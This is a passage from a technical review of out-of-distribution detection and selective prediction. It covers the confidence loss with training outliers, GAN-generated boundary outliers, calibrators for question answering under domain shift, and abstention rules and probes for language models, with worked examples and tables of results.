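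Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out the predictions that minimise this loss, assuming unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit anything. At a given input x, inliers contribute to the loss in proportion to p_in(x), and their labels follow the true class probabilities q(y|x). Outliers contribute in proportion to β·p_out(x), with uniform labels. The best prediction is the weighted average of the two kinds of label:

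P(y|x) = w·q(y|x) + (1 − w)/K, where w = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + β·p_out(x))

Suppose an input would belong to one of ten classes with probability 0.98 if it were an inlier. If w is 0.5, the classifier's top probability is 0.54. If w is 0.01, it is 0.11, barely above the 0.10 of a uniform guess.

The weight w rises with p_in/p_out, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. The softmax score therefore combines the likelihood ratio with the classifier's ordinary confidence about the class. This combined score is slightly worse than the likelihood ratio alone when the test outliers match the training outliers, because an inlier whose class is ambiguous gets a low score. It has an advantage when they do not match, because the ordinary confidence can still help detect outliers.

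In the formula, p_out is the distribution of the training outliers. The formula does not constrain the network's output where neither inliers nor training outliers occur, so the output there depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Calibration in the strict sense

The title of the 2017 paper uses "calibrated" loosely. Strictly, a classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so that 30% of the predictions it makes with 30% confidence are right. An outlier has no right class, so a uniform prediction on one is a convention for "don't know". A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated on inliers and still give confident predictions on noise, because calibration is usually tested only on inliers.

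Lee and colleagues measured strict calibration on inliers for the version of their method that generates its own outliers. They used expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The error fell from 18.5% to 14.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 5.3% to 5.1% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits.

Dividing the ordinary classifier's outputs by a well-chosen temperature did more, cutting the CIFAR-10 calibration error to 7.1%. Combining this with the confidence loss cut it to 6.2%. The confidence loss thus improves strict calibration a little as a side effect, but rescaling with a single parameter improves it more.

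The 18.5% also suggests how confident the classifier was. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was only 80.1%, so if it was consistently overconfident, its average confidence was close to 99%. The softmax baseline uses confidence to detect outliers, so it has little basis for distinguishing them when a network is nearly certain about everything.

### Where the outliers should lie

Lee and colleagues used two-dimensional data to explore which outliers are most useful for training. They drew two classes from Gaussian distributions inside a square running from −50 to 50 on each axis, and used the confidence loss to train a network with two hidden layers of 500 units.

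One run used 100 outliers scattered over the whole square, and the network was still overconfident in the regions around the two classes. The other run used 100 outliers drawn from a smaller square, from −20 to 20. The network was then confident only on the classes and unsure everywhere else in the large square, including the parts that contained no training outliers.

One reason is that the outliers are sparser in the large square, which has one for every 100 units of area, while the small square has one for every 16. About 625 outliers would fill the large square as densely, and Lee and colleagues expected that enough of them would give the same result. The number needed grows quickly with dimension. In ten dimensions, the larger box would need some 9,500 times as many outliers as the smaller one to be equally dense, and a small colour image has 3,072 dimensions. Lee and colleagues concluded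 that it is more efficient to use outliers near the inliers. This conclusion rests on their intuition, the subject of much of the later criticism, that the effect of such outliers "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space".

### Outliers seen and unseen in training

In the main image test, they trained VGGNet, a 13-layer image classifier, on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the known outliers, and then swapped the two datasets. They tested each classifier on the outliers it had seen and on three sets it had not. The table gives FPR95, in per cent, using the softmax score.

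| Inliers | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (seen) | 52.6 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 53.7 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | Gaussian noise | 43.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (seen) | 86.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86.4 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 86.0 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97.2 | 96.7 |

In both cases the classifier learned to reject the outliers it trained on almost perfectly. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and SVHN as the training outliers, the share of SVHN images it detected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%. However, the share of TinyImageNet images it detected fell from 13.6% to 9.9%, and the share of LSUN images also fell. With SVHN as the inliers, the classifier detected nearly every unseen outlier too. The penalty did not reduce classification accuracy, which rose by less than half a point in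 both cases.

The pattern was the same with a second architecture, AlexNet, and ODIN did not fix it. With AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN's FPR95 on TinyImageNet was 88.6% after ordinary training and 91.6% after training with the confidence loss.

These classifiers were weak even for the time. On CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, the VGGNet's baseline FPR95 was more than twice that of the DenseNet used for ODIN. But the problem remains with a better network. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on a Wide ResNet with about 95% accuracy, again using SVHN as the known outliers.

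| Test outliers | Ordinary training | Confidence loss with SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (seen) | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| LSUN classrooms | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9 | 60.6 |
| OpenImages (varied photographs) | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images (web images) | 60.5 | 55.9 |
| CelebA (faces) | 83.8 | 76.5 |
| Smooth noise | 62.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform noise | 75.7 | 92.0 |

Averaged over the seven unseen sets, FPR95 fell from 66.4% to 63.7%, so training on SVHN did no general harm here. It made detection somewhat better for some kinds of noise and somewhat worse for others, and it barely helped with ordinary photographs.

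### Why the two cases differ

Lee and colleagues attributed the CIFAR-10 result to SVHN not covering the other test outliers, and the formula for the trained classifier makes this explanation more precise. A TinyImageNet photograph looks far more like a CIFAR-10 image than like a house number. When SVHN supplies the outliers, nothing in training pushes the network to lower w for that photograph, so its score is roughly the ordinary confidence, which was already poor at detecting outliers. When SVHN is the inlier set and CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers, the same photograph resembles the known outliers, so the network gives it a w near zero and a nearly uniform prediction.

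The variety of the training images also matters. The house numbers in SVHN look much alike, so a network can separate them from the ten kinds of animal and vehicle in CIFAR-10 by recognising digits. If the digits are the outliers, the network learns roughly to be unsure about digits, which doesn't help with a classroom or a face, whereas if they are the inliers, it learns roughly to be confident only about digits, which excludes nearly everything else. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise blame a kind of overfitting to the known outliers on how easy it is to tell SVHN from CIFAR-10.

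Similarity does not explain the results for Gaussian noise, which resembles neither dataset. The SVHN classifier rejected all of it, while the CIFAR-10 classifier accepted nearly all of it. A rule that accepts only digits would reject noise, but how a network treats such inputs depends largely on how it extrapolates, as the opposite results for the two kinds of noise in the second table suggest.

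Lee and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an eleventh class for outliers, again using SVHN, and scored each input by how unlikely it was to belong to that class. This score estimates the likelihood ratio alone, without the classifier's ordinary confidence, and so isolates the part of the original score that fails. It detected 99.6% of SVHN images but none of the outliers in the three unseen sets. Its AUROC on TinyImageNet was 5%, the same reversal as in the one-dimensional example with known outliers at 4 and test outliers at −4.

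Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same weakness in a detector that shared its layers with the classifier and was trained only to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Its AUROC was 100% on SVHN but 37% on LSUN classrooms. Training with the confidence loss gave an AUROC of 92% on the classrooms, the same as ordinary training.

### Generating outliers at the boundary

Since a poorly chosen dataset helps so little, Lee and colleagues proposed using a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce outliers close to the inliers. A GAN is two networks trained together. The generator G turns random numbers z into images. The discriminator D receives real training images and generated ones and estimates the probability that each is real. Ordinary GAN training adjusts G to raise D's estimates for the generated images, so that these images come to resemble the training data.

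The modified generator has an extra term in its loss:

generator loss = β · KL(U‖P(y|G(z))) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

The first term is the confidence penalty again, which is small when the classifier is unsure. The second is the usual GAN term, which is small when the discriminator classifies the image as real. Both terms can be small at once only near the edge of the training data. The table gives worked examples for three hypothetical images and a ten-class classifier, with β = 1.

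| Generated image | Classifier's output | D | Penalty | log(1 − D) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of one class | 0.91, nine of 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.85 | −0.69 | 1.16 |
| Far from the data | uniform | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| At the edge of the data | uniform | 0.4 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

Training repeats three steps. The first updates the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones, and the second updates the generator to lower its loss. The third updates the classifier with the confidence loss on a batch of labelled inliers and a batch of generated images, which serve as the outliers. None of the steps uses real outliers.

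The results below are FPR95 for the VGGNet. The last column shows results with an added term that penalises similarity among generated images. Lee and colleagues made this term optional because it complicated training for a modest gain.

| Inliers | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Real outliers | Generated outliers | Generated, with diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | 0.1 (seen) | 9.9 | 7.7 |
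| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 51.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 53.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.3 | 0.2 (seen) | 74.6 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86.4 | 90.1 | 65.0 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 86.0 | 89.5 | 60.9 | 50.9 |

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, generated outliers were clearly better than SVHN images for learning to detect unseen photographs, although the classifier still accepted well over half of those photographs. For a classifier trained on SVHN, real CIFAR-10 images worked at least as well as generated outliers in every comparison. Generated outliers were therefore an improvement only when the known outliers were poorly chosen. Samples from an ordinary GAN, trained without the extra term, also helped in many cases, but never as much.

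### The tuning behind these results

Lee and colleagues trained the weights of the GAN version only on inliers, but they chose its penalty weight β, batch size and learning rate using 1,000 randomly selected images from each outlier dataset. They tried 126 combinations (21 values of β from 0 to 2, two batch sizes and three learning rates) and kept the one with the lowest detection error. Their description of the method as using only inliers for training is therefore true only of the weights, and the GAN results are semi-supervised in the same way as ODIN's.

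It is less clear which dataset was used for tuning when SVHN served as the known outliers for CIFAR-10. The grid includes β = 0, which switches the penalty off, so tuning on TinyImageNet could have recovered something close to the ordinary classifier. The reported result was worse than that classifier's, so the tuning probably used SVHN.

Hendrycks and colleagues reran the GAN method from its public code with the default settings. They trained one Wide ResNet per inlier dataset and tested it on all the outlier sets without adjusting anything for a particular one. Their false-positive rate is the share of inliers flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

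| Inliers | False-positive rate: softmax baseline, with GAN | AUROC: softmax baseline, with GAN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.3, 37.3 | 88.1, 89.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6, 66.2 | 67.2, 69.3 |

AUROC rose by about two points, and the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 got worse. These results are much weaker than the original ones. The rerun changed the network and the test outliers as well as the tuning, so it does not show how much of the original improvement came from tuning alone. But it suggests that a developer without a sample of the test outliers should expect little improvement from the method.

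### Do the generated outliers cover the boundary?

Generated outliers work as intended only if they surround the inliers and if being unsure at the boundary makes the classifier unsure further out. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) tested both conditions in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and found problems with each.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, become arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. Such a network is piecewise linear, so far enough along a straight line each class output changes at a constant rate. If two classes have outputs 2 + 0.5t and 1 + 0.3t at distance t, the gap between them is 1 + 0.2t, and the top probability is 0.73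 at t = 0, 0.95 at t = 10 and 0.99998 at t = 50. Only an exact tie between the largest slopes would prevent this, and the confidence loss does not enforce a tie far from the outliers.

Vernekar and colleagues reproduced the effect in two dimensions. They centred two Gaussian classes at −10 and 10 on the horizontal axis and trained a network like Lee's on outliers close around them. Over a square from −50 to 50, the network made highly confident predictions on many distant outliers. Changing the number of units or the input dimension gave similar results, but sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, made the effect milder. When they spread the training outliers over the whole square, the confidence loss worked well.

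This seems to contradict the 2017 experiment, in which outliers from the small square were enough. The results probably differ because the 2017 outliers filled a sizeable region around the classes, while the later ones lay close to the edges. Pixel values are bounded, so the mathematical result about unlimited distance does not apply directly to images, although a network can become overconfident at finite distances.

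In the 2017 demonstration on two Gaussian classes, the generated points traced the boundary neatly, but Lee and colleagues had first trained the classifier on outliers sampled from a box around the data. The classifier therefore already encoded the boundary, which the generator is supposed to supply. In a later test of coverage, the GAN and the classifier were trained together from scratch. Even after much tuning, the generated points landed close to the inliers but covered only part of the boundary and were not very diverse. A plausible reason is that the generator's loss rewards any point where the classifier is unsure and the discriminator is fooled, so a cluster of such points on one side satisfies it as well as a complete ring.

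Their remedy was to add an extra class for outliers. In two dimensions, with outliers all around the inliers, the network assigned the distant regions to this class and classified the far outliers correctly. They could not prove that it always would. The same approach failed completely on unseen outliers in Lee's experiment with SVHN. The two results are compatible, since house numbers lie in one direction from CIFAR-10 and do not surround it. The extra class is therefore risky when the known outliers may not surround the inliers.

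Meinke and Hein dealt with distant regions differently, by building the weighted average P = w·q + (1 − w)/K into the classifier. They computed w from two density models, one for inliers and one for a broad set of outliers. Each model is a mixture of Gaussians, and the outlier components are wider, so far from the data the outlier density always dominates and w falls to zero. They could therefore prove that the predictions approach uniform beyond a calculable distance. The guarantee covers distant inputs and regions around noise images, but is much weaker for near outliers.

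Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reverse the generator's goal. Their generator searches for images that are unlike the training data but that the classifier is confident about, and the classifier then learns to be unsure about them. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, they report an AUROC about 12% higher on average than the boundary GAN's across three outlier datasets. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, generate outliers as internal features of the network instead of as images, moving gradually from easy ones to hard ones.

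Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, replaced the GAN with a procedure aimed at coverage. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, to model the surface on which the training images lie. They made one kind of outlier by pushing training images off that surface and another by sampling its sparse outer regions, then trained a classifier with an extra class for both kinds. The table compares FPR95 on greyscale images of digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

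| Inliers | Outliers | Softmax baseline | Boundary GAN | Autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5 | 87.4 | 4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST, classes 5–9 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 19.7 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 | MNIST, digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 23.0 |

In three of the four rows, the boundary GAN was slightly worse than the plain softmax baseline. The new outliers gave much better results in the first three rows but the worst of all on unseen digits, which are the outliers nearest to their inliers. Because the comparison changes both the outliers and the form of the classifier, we cannot tell whether better coverage alone produced the gain. Coverage is also limited in practice, since each MNIST image has 776 independent directions leading off the modelled surface and the procedure samples only a few.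 Vernekar and colleagues chose the hyperparameters using in-distribution accuracy and AUROC on one real outlier set, synthetic letters for MNIST and handwritten letters for Fashion-MNIST.

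## Selective prediction: deciding when to answer under a change of domain

The confidence loss makes sense when an outlier has no correct class, as with a house number shown to an animal classifier. But a question-answering system trained on Wikipedia passages can often answer a question about a news article, so refusing every such question would lose many correct answers.

In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer any input, and it should decline the ones it would get wrong, whether or not they are outliers. Like an outlier detector, the model compares a score with a threshold, but the score measures confidence in the answer. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk.

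Suppose a system receives five questions from its training domain and five from other domains, and would answer four of the familiar questions and two of the unfamiliar ones correctly. A perfect outlier detector accepts only the five familiar questions, which gives 50% coverage and 20% risk. A perfect selective predictor answers the six questions the system would get right, which gives 60% coverage and zero risk. It would make three mistakes as an outlier detector, because it rejects one familiar question and accepts two unfamiliar ones.

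### A calibrator trained on one other domain

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied this problem with BERT-base, a small language model by current standards. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, the model assigns a probability to every span of text in the passage and answers with the most probable one. The softmax baseline uses that probability as the confidence score.

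Their alternative is a calibrator, a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. The calibrator is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. It uses seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the model's five highest probabilities. The question-answering model does not change.

The outliers came from five other datasets: NewsQA (news articles), TriviaQA and SearchQA (trivia questions with web snippets), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and Natural Questions. Each experiment took its tuning outliers from one dataset, the known domain, and its test outliers from another, the unseen domain. Kamath and colleagues trained the calibrator on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from the known domain, and used 400 more of each to set its hyperparameters. They tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions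 mixed with 4,000 from the unseen domain, and averaged the results over all 20 ordered pairs of datasets.

The table gives coverage, in per cent, at the thresholds where 80% and 90% of answers are right. The last column is the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better).

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 48.2 | 21.1 | 20.5 |
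| Softmax baseline, with the known domain added to the model's own training | 51.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 | 19.3 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known domain | 56.1 | 29.4 | 18.5 |
| Perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones | 74.9 | 66.6 | 9.6 |

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator answers 7.8 percentage points more of the questions than the baseline. A calibrator trained on the same number of questions from SQuAD alone gains 5.4 points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on outliers. Including questions from the known outlier domain in training adds the other 2.4 points.

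The known domain's contribution shrinks further with a better confidence score. Kamath and colleagues also used test-time dropout, running the model 30 times on each question with random units switched off and averaging the probability of the answer. With this score, which uses no outliers, the model can answer 57.5% of questions at 80% accuracy, slightly more than with the calibrator in the table, although it is 30 times as slow. A calibrator given the dropout results reached 58.4% when trained on SQuAD alone and 60.0% when the known domain was added.

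### Why not just detect the outliers?

Kamath and colleagues trained an outlier detector on the same features and mixture of SQuAD and known-domain questions, and used it to decide when to answer. At 80% accuracy, this method answered only 37.9% of questions, far fewer than the softmax baseline.

Even a perfect detector would have done worse than the calibrator. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and, on average, 39% of the unfamiliar questions. At 80% accuracy, a perfect detector would accept the SQuAD half of the test and almost nothing else, for a coverage of about 51%. It could not reach 90% accuracy unless it also ranked the SQuAD questions by difficulty. At 80% accuracy, the calibrator answered roughly a third of the unfamiliar questions and got about 60% of them right.

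The softmax baseline has a different weakness, which is that the same probability corresponds to different accuracy in different domains. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere. With a single threshold, the model therefore answers too many unfamiliar questions and too few familiar ones. When the test questions were all from SQuAD or all unfamiliar, the calibrator had almost no advantage, because a score that is off by a similar amount on every question still ranks the questions well.

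Passage length probably helps the calibrator because it differs a lot between datasets and so gives some indication of the domain. Removing passage length lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%, a larger drop than removing the known domain caused. Removing the softmax probabilities lowered it to 24.6%.

### How much the known domain matters

The calibrator beat the softmax baseline on every pair of datasets, and the gain was larger when the known and unseen domains were alike. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, helped each other most. NewsQA, the only other dataset not built on Wikipedia, helped with both. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because none of them focuses on questions that combine several facts.

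These results are better than those for the confidence loss, where training on house numbers made a CIFAR-10 classifier worse at detecting some photographs. One likely reason is that the calibrator has only seven inputs, the most useful of which are the model's own probabilities. However, each pair is compared with the softmax baseline, which the calibrator trained on SQuAD alone also beats on average, so these results do not show that every known domain helped.

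The advice changes if the developer has questions from the domain where the system will be used. Adding 2,000 of them to the model's own training data and using the softmax baseline gave an area of 16.4, better than the 17.9 from training a calibrator on them. On SearchQA, this raised the model's accuracy from 18% to 60%. But training on the same 2,000 SearchQA questions left accuracy on HotpotQA at about 44%, so it is not worthwhile if the system will be used in a different domain.

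Some measured errors come from the grading, which accepts only exact matches with the listed answers. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident mistakes on TriviaQA by a calibrator trained on NewsQA. In 62 of them, the answer was a valid alternative or differed from a listed answer only slightly in where the span began or ended.

### When better outlier detection hurts

In image classification, an outlier usually belongs to none of the classes, so any class predicted for it is wrong. Xia and Bouganis (2022) study this case in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. Here a good score should rank correctly classified inliers above both outliers and misclassified inliers, whereas ordinary outlier detection counts rejecting a misclassified inlier as an error.

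Some methods improve outlier detection by raising the scores of misclassified inliers. The energy score, for example, is the logarithm of the sum of exp(z) over the class outputs z. If a three-class network outputs 10, 10 and 0, the first two classes tie with a probability of 0.5 each, and the energy is 10.7. If it outputs 10, 0 and 0, the first class clearly leads, but the energy is lower, at 10.0.

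Xia and Bouganis measured the effect on a network that classified photographs from 200 ImageNet classes with a 19% error rate. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified inliers. The table shows the percentages of other inputs that each threshold accepted.

| Score | Misclassified inliers accepted | Outliers accepted (mean of nine sets) | Near outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
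| Softmax baseline | 52.1 | 43.3 | 59.7 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 | 68.7 |
| SIRC | 54.0 | 30.1 | 58.9 |

Energy accepts fewer outliers on average but many more misclassified inputs, so it is the better choice only if outliers are common or especially harmful to accept. It also accepts more of the near outliers, which come from ImageNet classes similar to the 200 in-distribution classes.

SIRC, the method Xia and Bouganis propose, starts from a softmax-based score S₁ and adjusts it with a second score S₂ that carries no class information, such as the size of the network's internal features:

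score = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

Here S₁max is the highest possible value of S₁, a is three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ on inliers, and b is one over that standard deviation. When S₂ is at its mean, the second factor is 1.05, so the combined score depends almost entirely on the softmax-based score S₁. When S₂ is six standard deviations below its mean, the factor is 21, and an input with a top probability of 0.99 scores the same as an ordinary input with 0.80. SIRC needs no outliers, but it relies on S₂ being low for the outliers that occur in use. If S₂ isn't low for them, the result is close to using S₁ alone.

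### The best rule for rejecting both

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule. Let w be the cost of a wrong answer on an inlier, r the cost of rejecting an inlier and m the cost of answering an outlier, with m adjusted for how common outliers are. At an input x, rejecting costs r·p_in(x). Answering costs w·p_in(x) times the chance of error, plus m·p_out(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) gives the rule: reject x if

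w · (1 − max P(y|x)) + m · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > r

The first term is the chance of error on an inlier, and the second is the likelihood ratio. If m is zero, the rule rejects when the chance of error exceeds r/w. This is Chow's rule, the classical result for selective prediction. If w is zero, the rule reduces to the likelihood-ratio test for outliers. The table gives worked examples for four inputs with w = 0.5, m = 0.4 and r = 0.1.

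| Input | Top class probability | Likelihood ratio | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a known class | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.025 + 0.02 = 0.045 | Answer |
| Ambiguous picture of a known class | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.15 + 0.004 = 0.154 | Reject |
| Looks like an outlier, one class strongly favoured | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 | Reject |
| Slightly doubtful on both counts | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.075 + 0.04 = 0.115 | Reject |

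Neither term alone would reject the last input.

The softmax baseline can't replace this rule, because a classifier computes its probabilities as if every input belonged to a known class. Suppose an image has a 9% chance of being a cat, a 1% chance of being a dog and a 90% chance of being something else. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. If a second image has a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, so the baseline rejects the second image before the first. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases no threshold makes the baseline match the best rule.

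Estimating the second term requires a sample of outliers. Narasimhan and colleagues tested the rule without one by replacing the ratio of inlier to outlier density with an existing detection score. They also tested it with a "wild" sample that mixed inliers and outliers, training the classifier on the additional task of separating this sample from labelled inliers.

The wild sample needs a correction because it contains inliers. If a share π of it is inliers, the ratio of wild density to inlier density at x is π + (1 − π)R, where R is the outlier-to-inlier likelihood ratio. On inputs that are certainly inliers, R is zero, so the measured ratio estimates π. Subtracting π and dividing by 1 − π then recovers R. With π = 0.1, a measured ratio of 0.55 gives R = 0.5.

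The next table compares the softmax baseline, the rule without outliers (using the size of the internal features as the substitute) and the rule with a wild sample, with CIFAR-100 as the inliers. Each figure is the area under a risk–coverage curve that counts an accepted outlier as three times as bad as a wrong answer on an inlier, so lower is better. The training outliers were random web images in the middle column and came from the same dataset as the test outliers in the last column.

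| Test outliers | Training outliers differ: baseline, without, with | Training outliers match: baseline, without, with |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.318, 0.223, 0.289 | 0.313, 0.196, 0.221 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.337, 0.286, 0.305 | 0.287, 0.210, 0.199 |
| LSUN | 0.325, 0.226, 0.243 | 0.325, 0.226, 0.209 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.392, 0.294, 0.187 | 0.300, 0.223, 0.215 |
| Textures | 0.350, 0.241, 0.249 | 0.402, 0.318, 0.218 |

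Using training outliers beat the version without them on four of the five sets when they matched the test outliers, but on only one when they differed. The matched experiment did better even though only 10% of its wild sample were outliers, compared with 90% in the other. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the poor estimate of the ratio to the mismatch.

The version without outliers needs a substitute score, which is hard to choose because a developer with no outliers has no direct way to test whether a score beats the softmax baseline. On ImageNet, the size of the internal features did worse than the baseline on all eight outlier sets. Another substitute, which measures how much of an image's features lie outside the directions typical of inliers, beat the baseline on five sets and did worse on three.

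In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to selective classification and find that scores based on likelihood ratios outperform existing ones when the input distribution changes between training and use.

### Abstention in language models

A large language model has no clear set of inliers, since people ask it about all kinds of subjects. The change of domain that matters is usually between the labelled questions a developer used to fit the rejection rule and the questions users ask.

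Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. Their baseline score, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true and comparing its outputs for the words "True" and "False". They converted this score into a probability using 500 labelled TriviaQA questions. Their alternative, a learned selector, is a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge whether an answer is right. They trained it on four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and calibrated it on the same 500 labelled questions.

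Both systems answer only if their estimated probability of being right exceeds a stated threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and abstaining scores zero, so answering scores above zero on average only if the risk is below 1 − τ. Terven and colleagues tested the rules on new TriviaQA questions and then, without refitting anything, on NQ-Open, which consists of real search queries. The table gives coverage and risk in per cent.

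| Threshold | Rule | TriviaQA: coverage, risk | NQ-Open: coverage, risk | Risk at which answering breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | P(True) | 40, 23 | 21, 63 | 35 |
| 0.65 | Selector | 41, 16 | 15, 46 | 35 |
| 0.85 | P(True) | 0.1, 0 | 0.2, 100 | 15 |
| 0.85 | Selector | 21, 11 | 4, 34 | 15 |

On TriviaQA the selector was clearly better than the P(True) rule, especially at the high threshold, where P(True) answered two of 2,000 questions. On NQ-Open the selector was still better on average, but never answering would have scored higher than either. The selector failed there mainly because its probability estimates were too high, so the fixed threshold let through too many mistakes. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell only from 85% to 79%, so it still ranked the answers fairly well.

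Exact-match grading accounts for part of the shortfall. Terven and colleagues reviewed a sample of 150 answers by hand and found 40 that the automatic grader wrongly marked as errors, 19 of them on NQ-Open. Correcting these raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open to just below zero.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar failure in smaller models. A threshold on P(True) worked well when calibrated on questions from the test distribution. When calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which covers popular and obscure subjects evenly, it did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than simply telling the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". That instruction raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at 0.75, but changing the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made a difference of less than one point.

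Statistical guarantees on risk assume that the calibration questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, so they may not hold after a change of domain. A common method picks the threshold with the highest coverage for which an upper confidence bound on the error rate stays within a chosen limit. Certifying an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29 answered calibration questions, even if every answer is correct. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a mild change in the mix of question types pushed the error rate over the limit in up to 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each group of questions eliminated these violations for two of three models on a set of school science questions, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

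### Do rejection rules transfer between domains?

Other researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether an answer is correct. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that a probe needs few labels within one domain. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 25 labelled examples gave 90% of the AUROC reached with the full data. Performance across domains depended on whether the labels came from one dataset or several. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for probes trained on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and tested either on TruthfulQA or on three other datasets. It also gives AUROC for probes trained on several datasets and tested on one left out.

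| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested elsewhere | Trained on several, tested on the one left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 90 | 66 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B | 93 | 39 | 81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-2 Large | 75 | 51 | 56 |

On another dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 18% and 47%, below chance, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 99%. This is the same kind of reversal as in the one-dimensional example with outliers on the opposite side. The signal is present in HaluEval, but in a different direction from the one the TruthfulQA probes learned. Cho and colleagues fed the models ready-made right and wrong answers, so it is unclear how well the probes would do on answers the models wrote themselves.

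*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports weaker transfer between tasks. Its probes mostly failed on new tasks, and training on a larger mixture of tasks did not help. The exception was factual recall, where probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions. The two results may differ because they come from different datasets, and neither gives a developer a way to know in advance whether a new domain is close enough to the training data.

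Similarity also probably explains a clear success in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), where a probe decides when a model should abandon a line of reasoning. Probes transferred between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the much harder OlympiadBench beat every baseline with their original thresholds. Both datasets are mathematics, so they differ more in difficulty than in subject.

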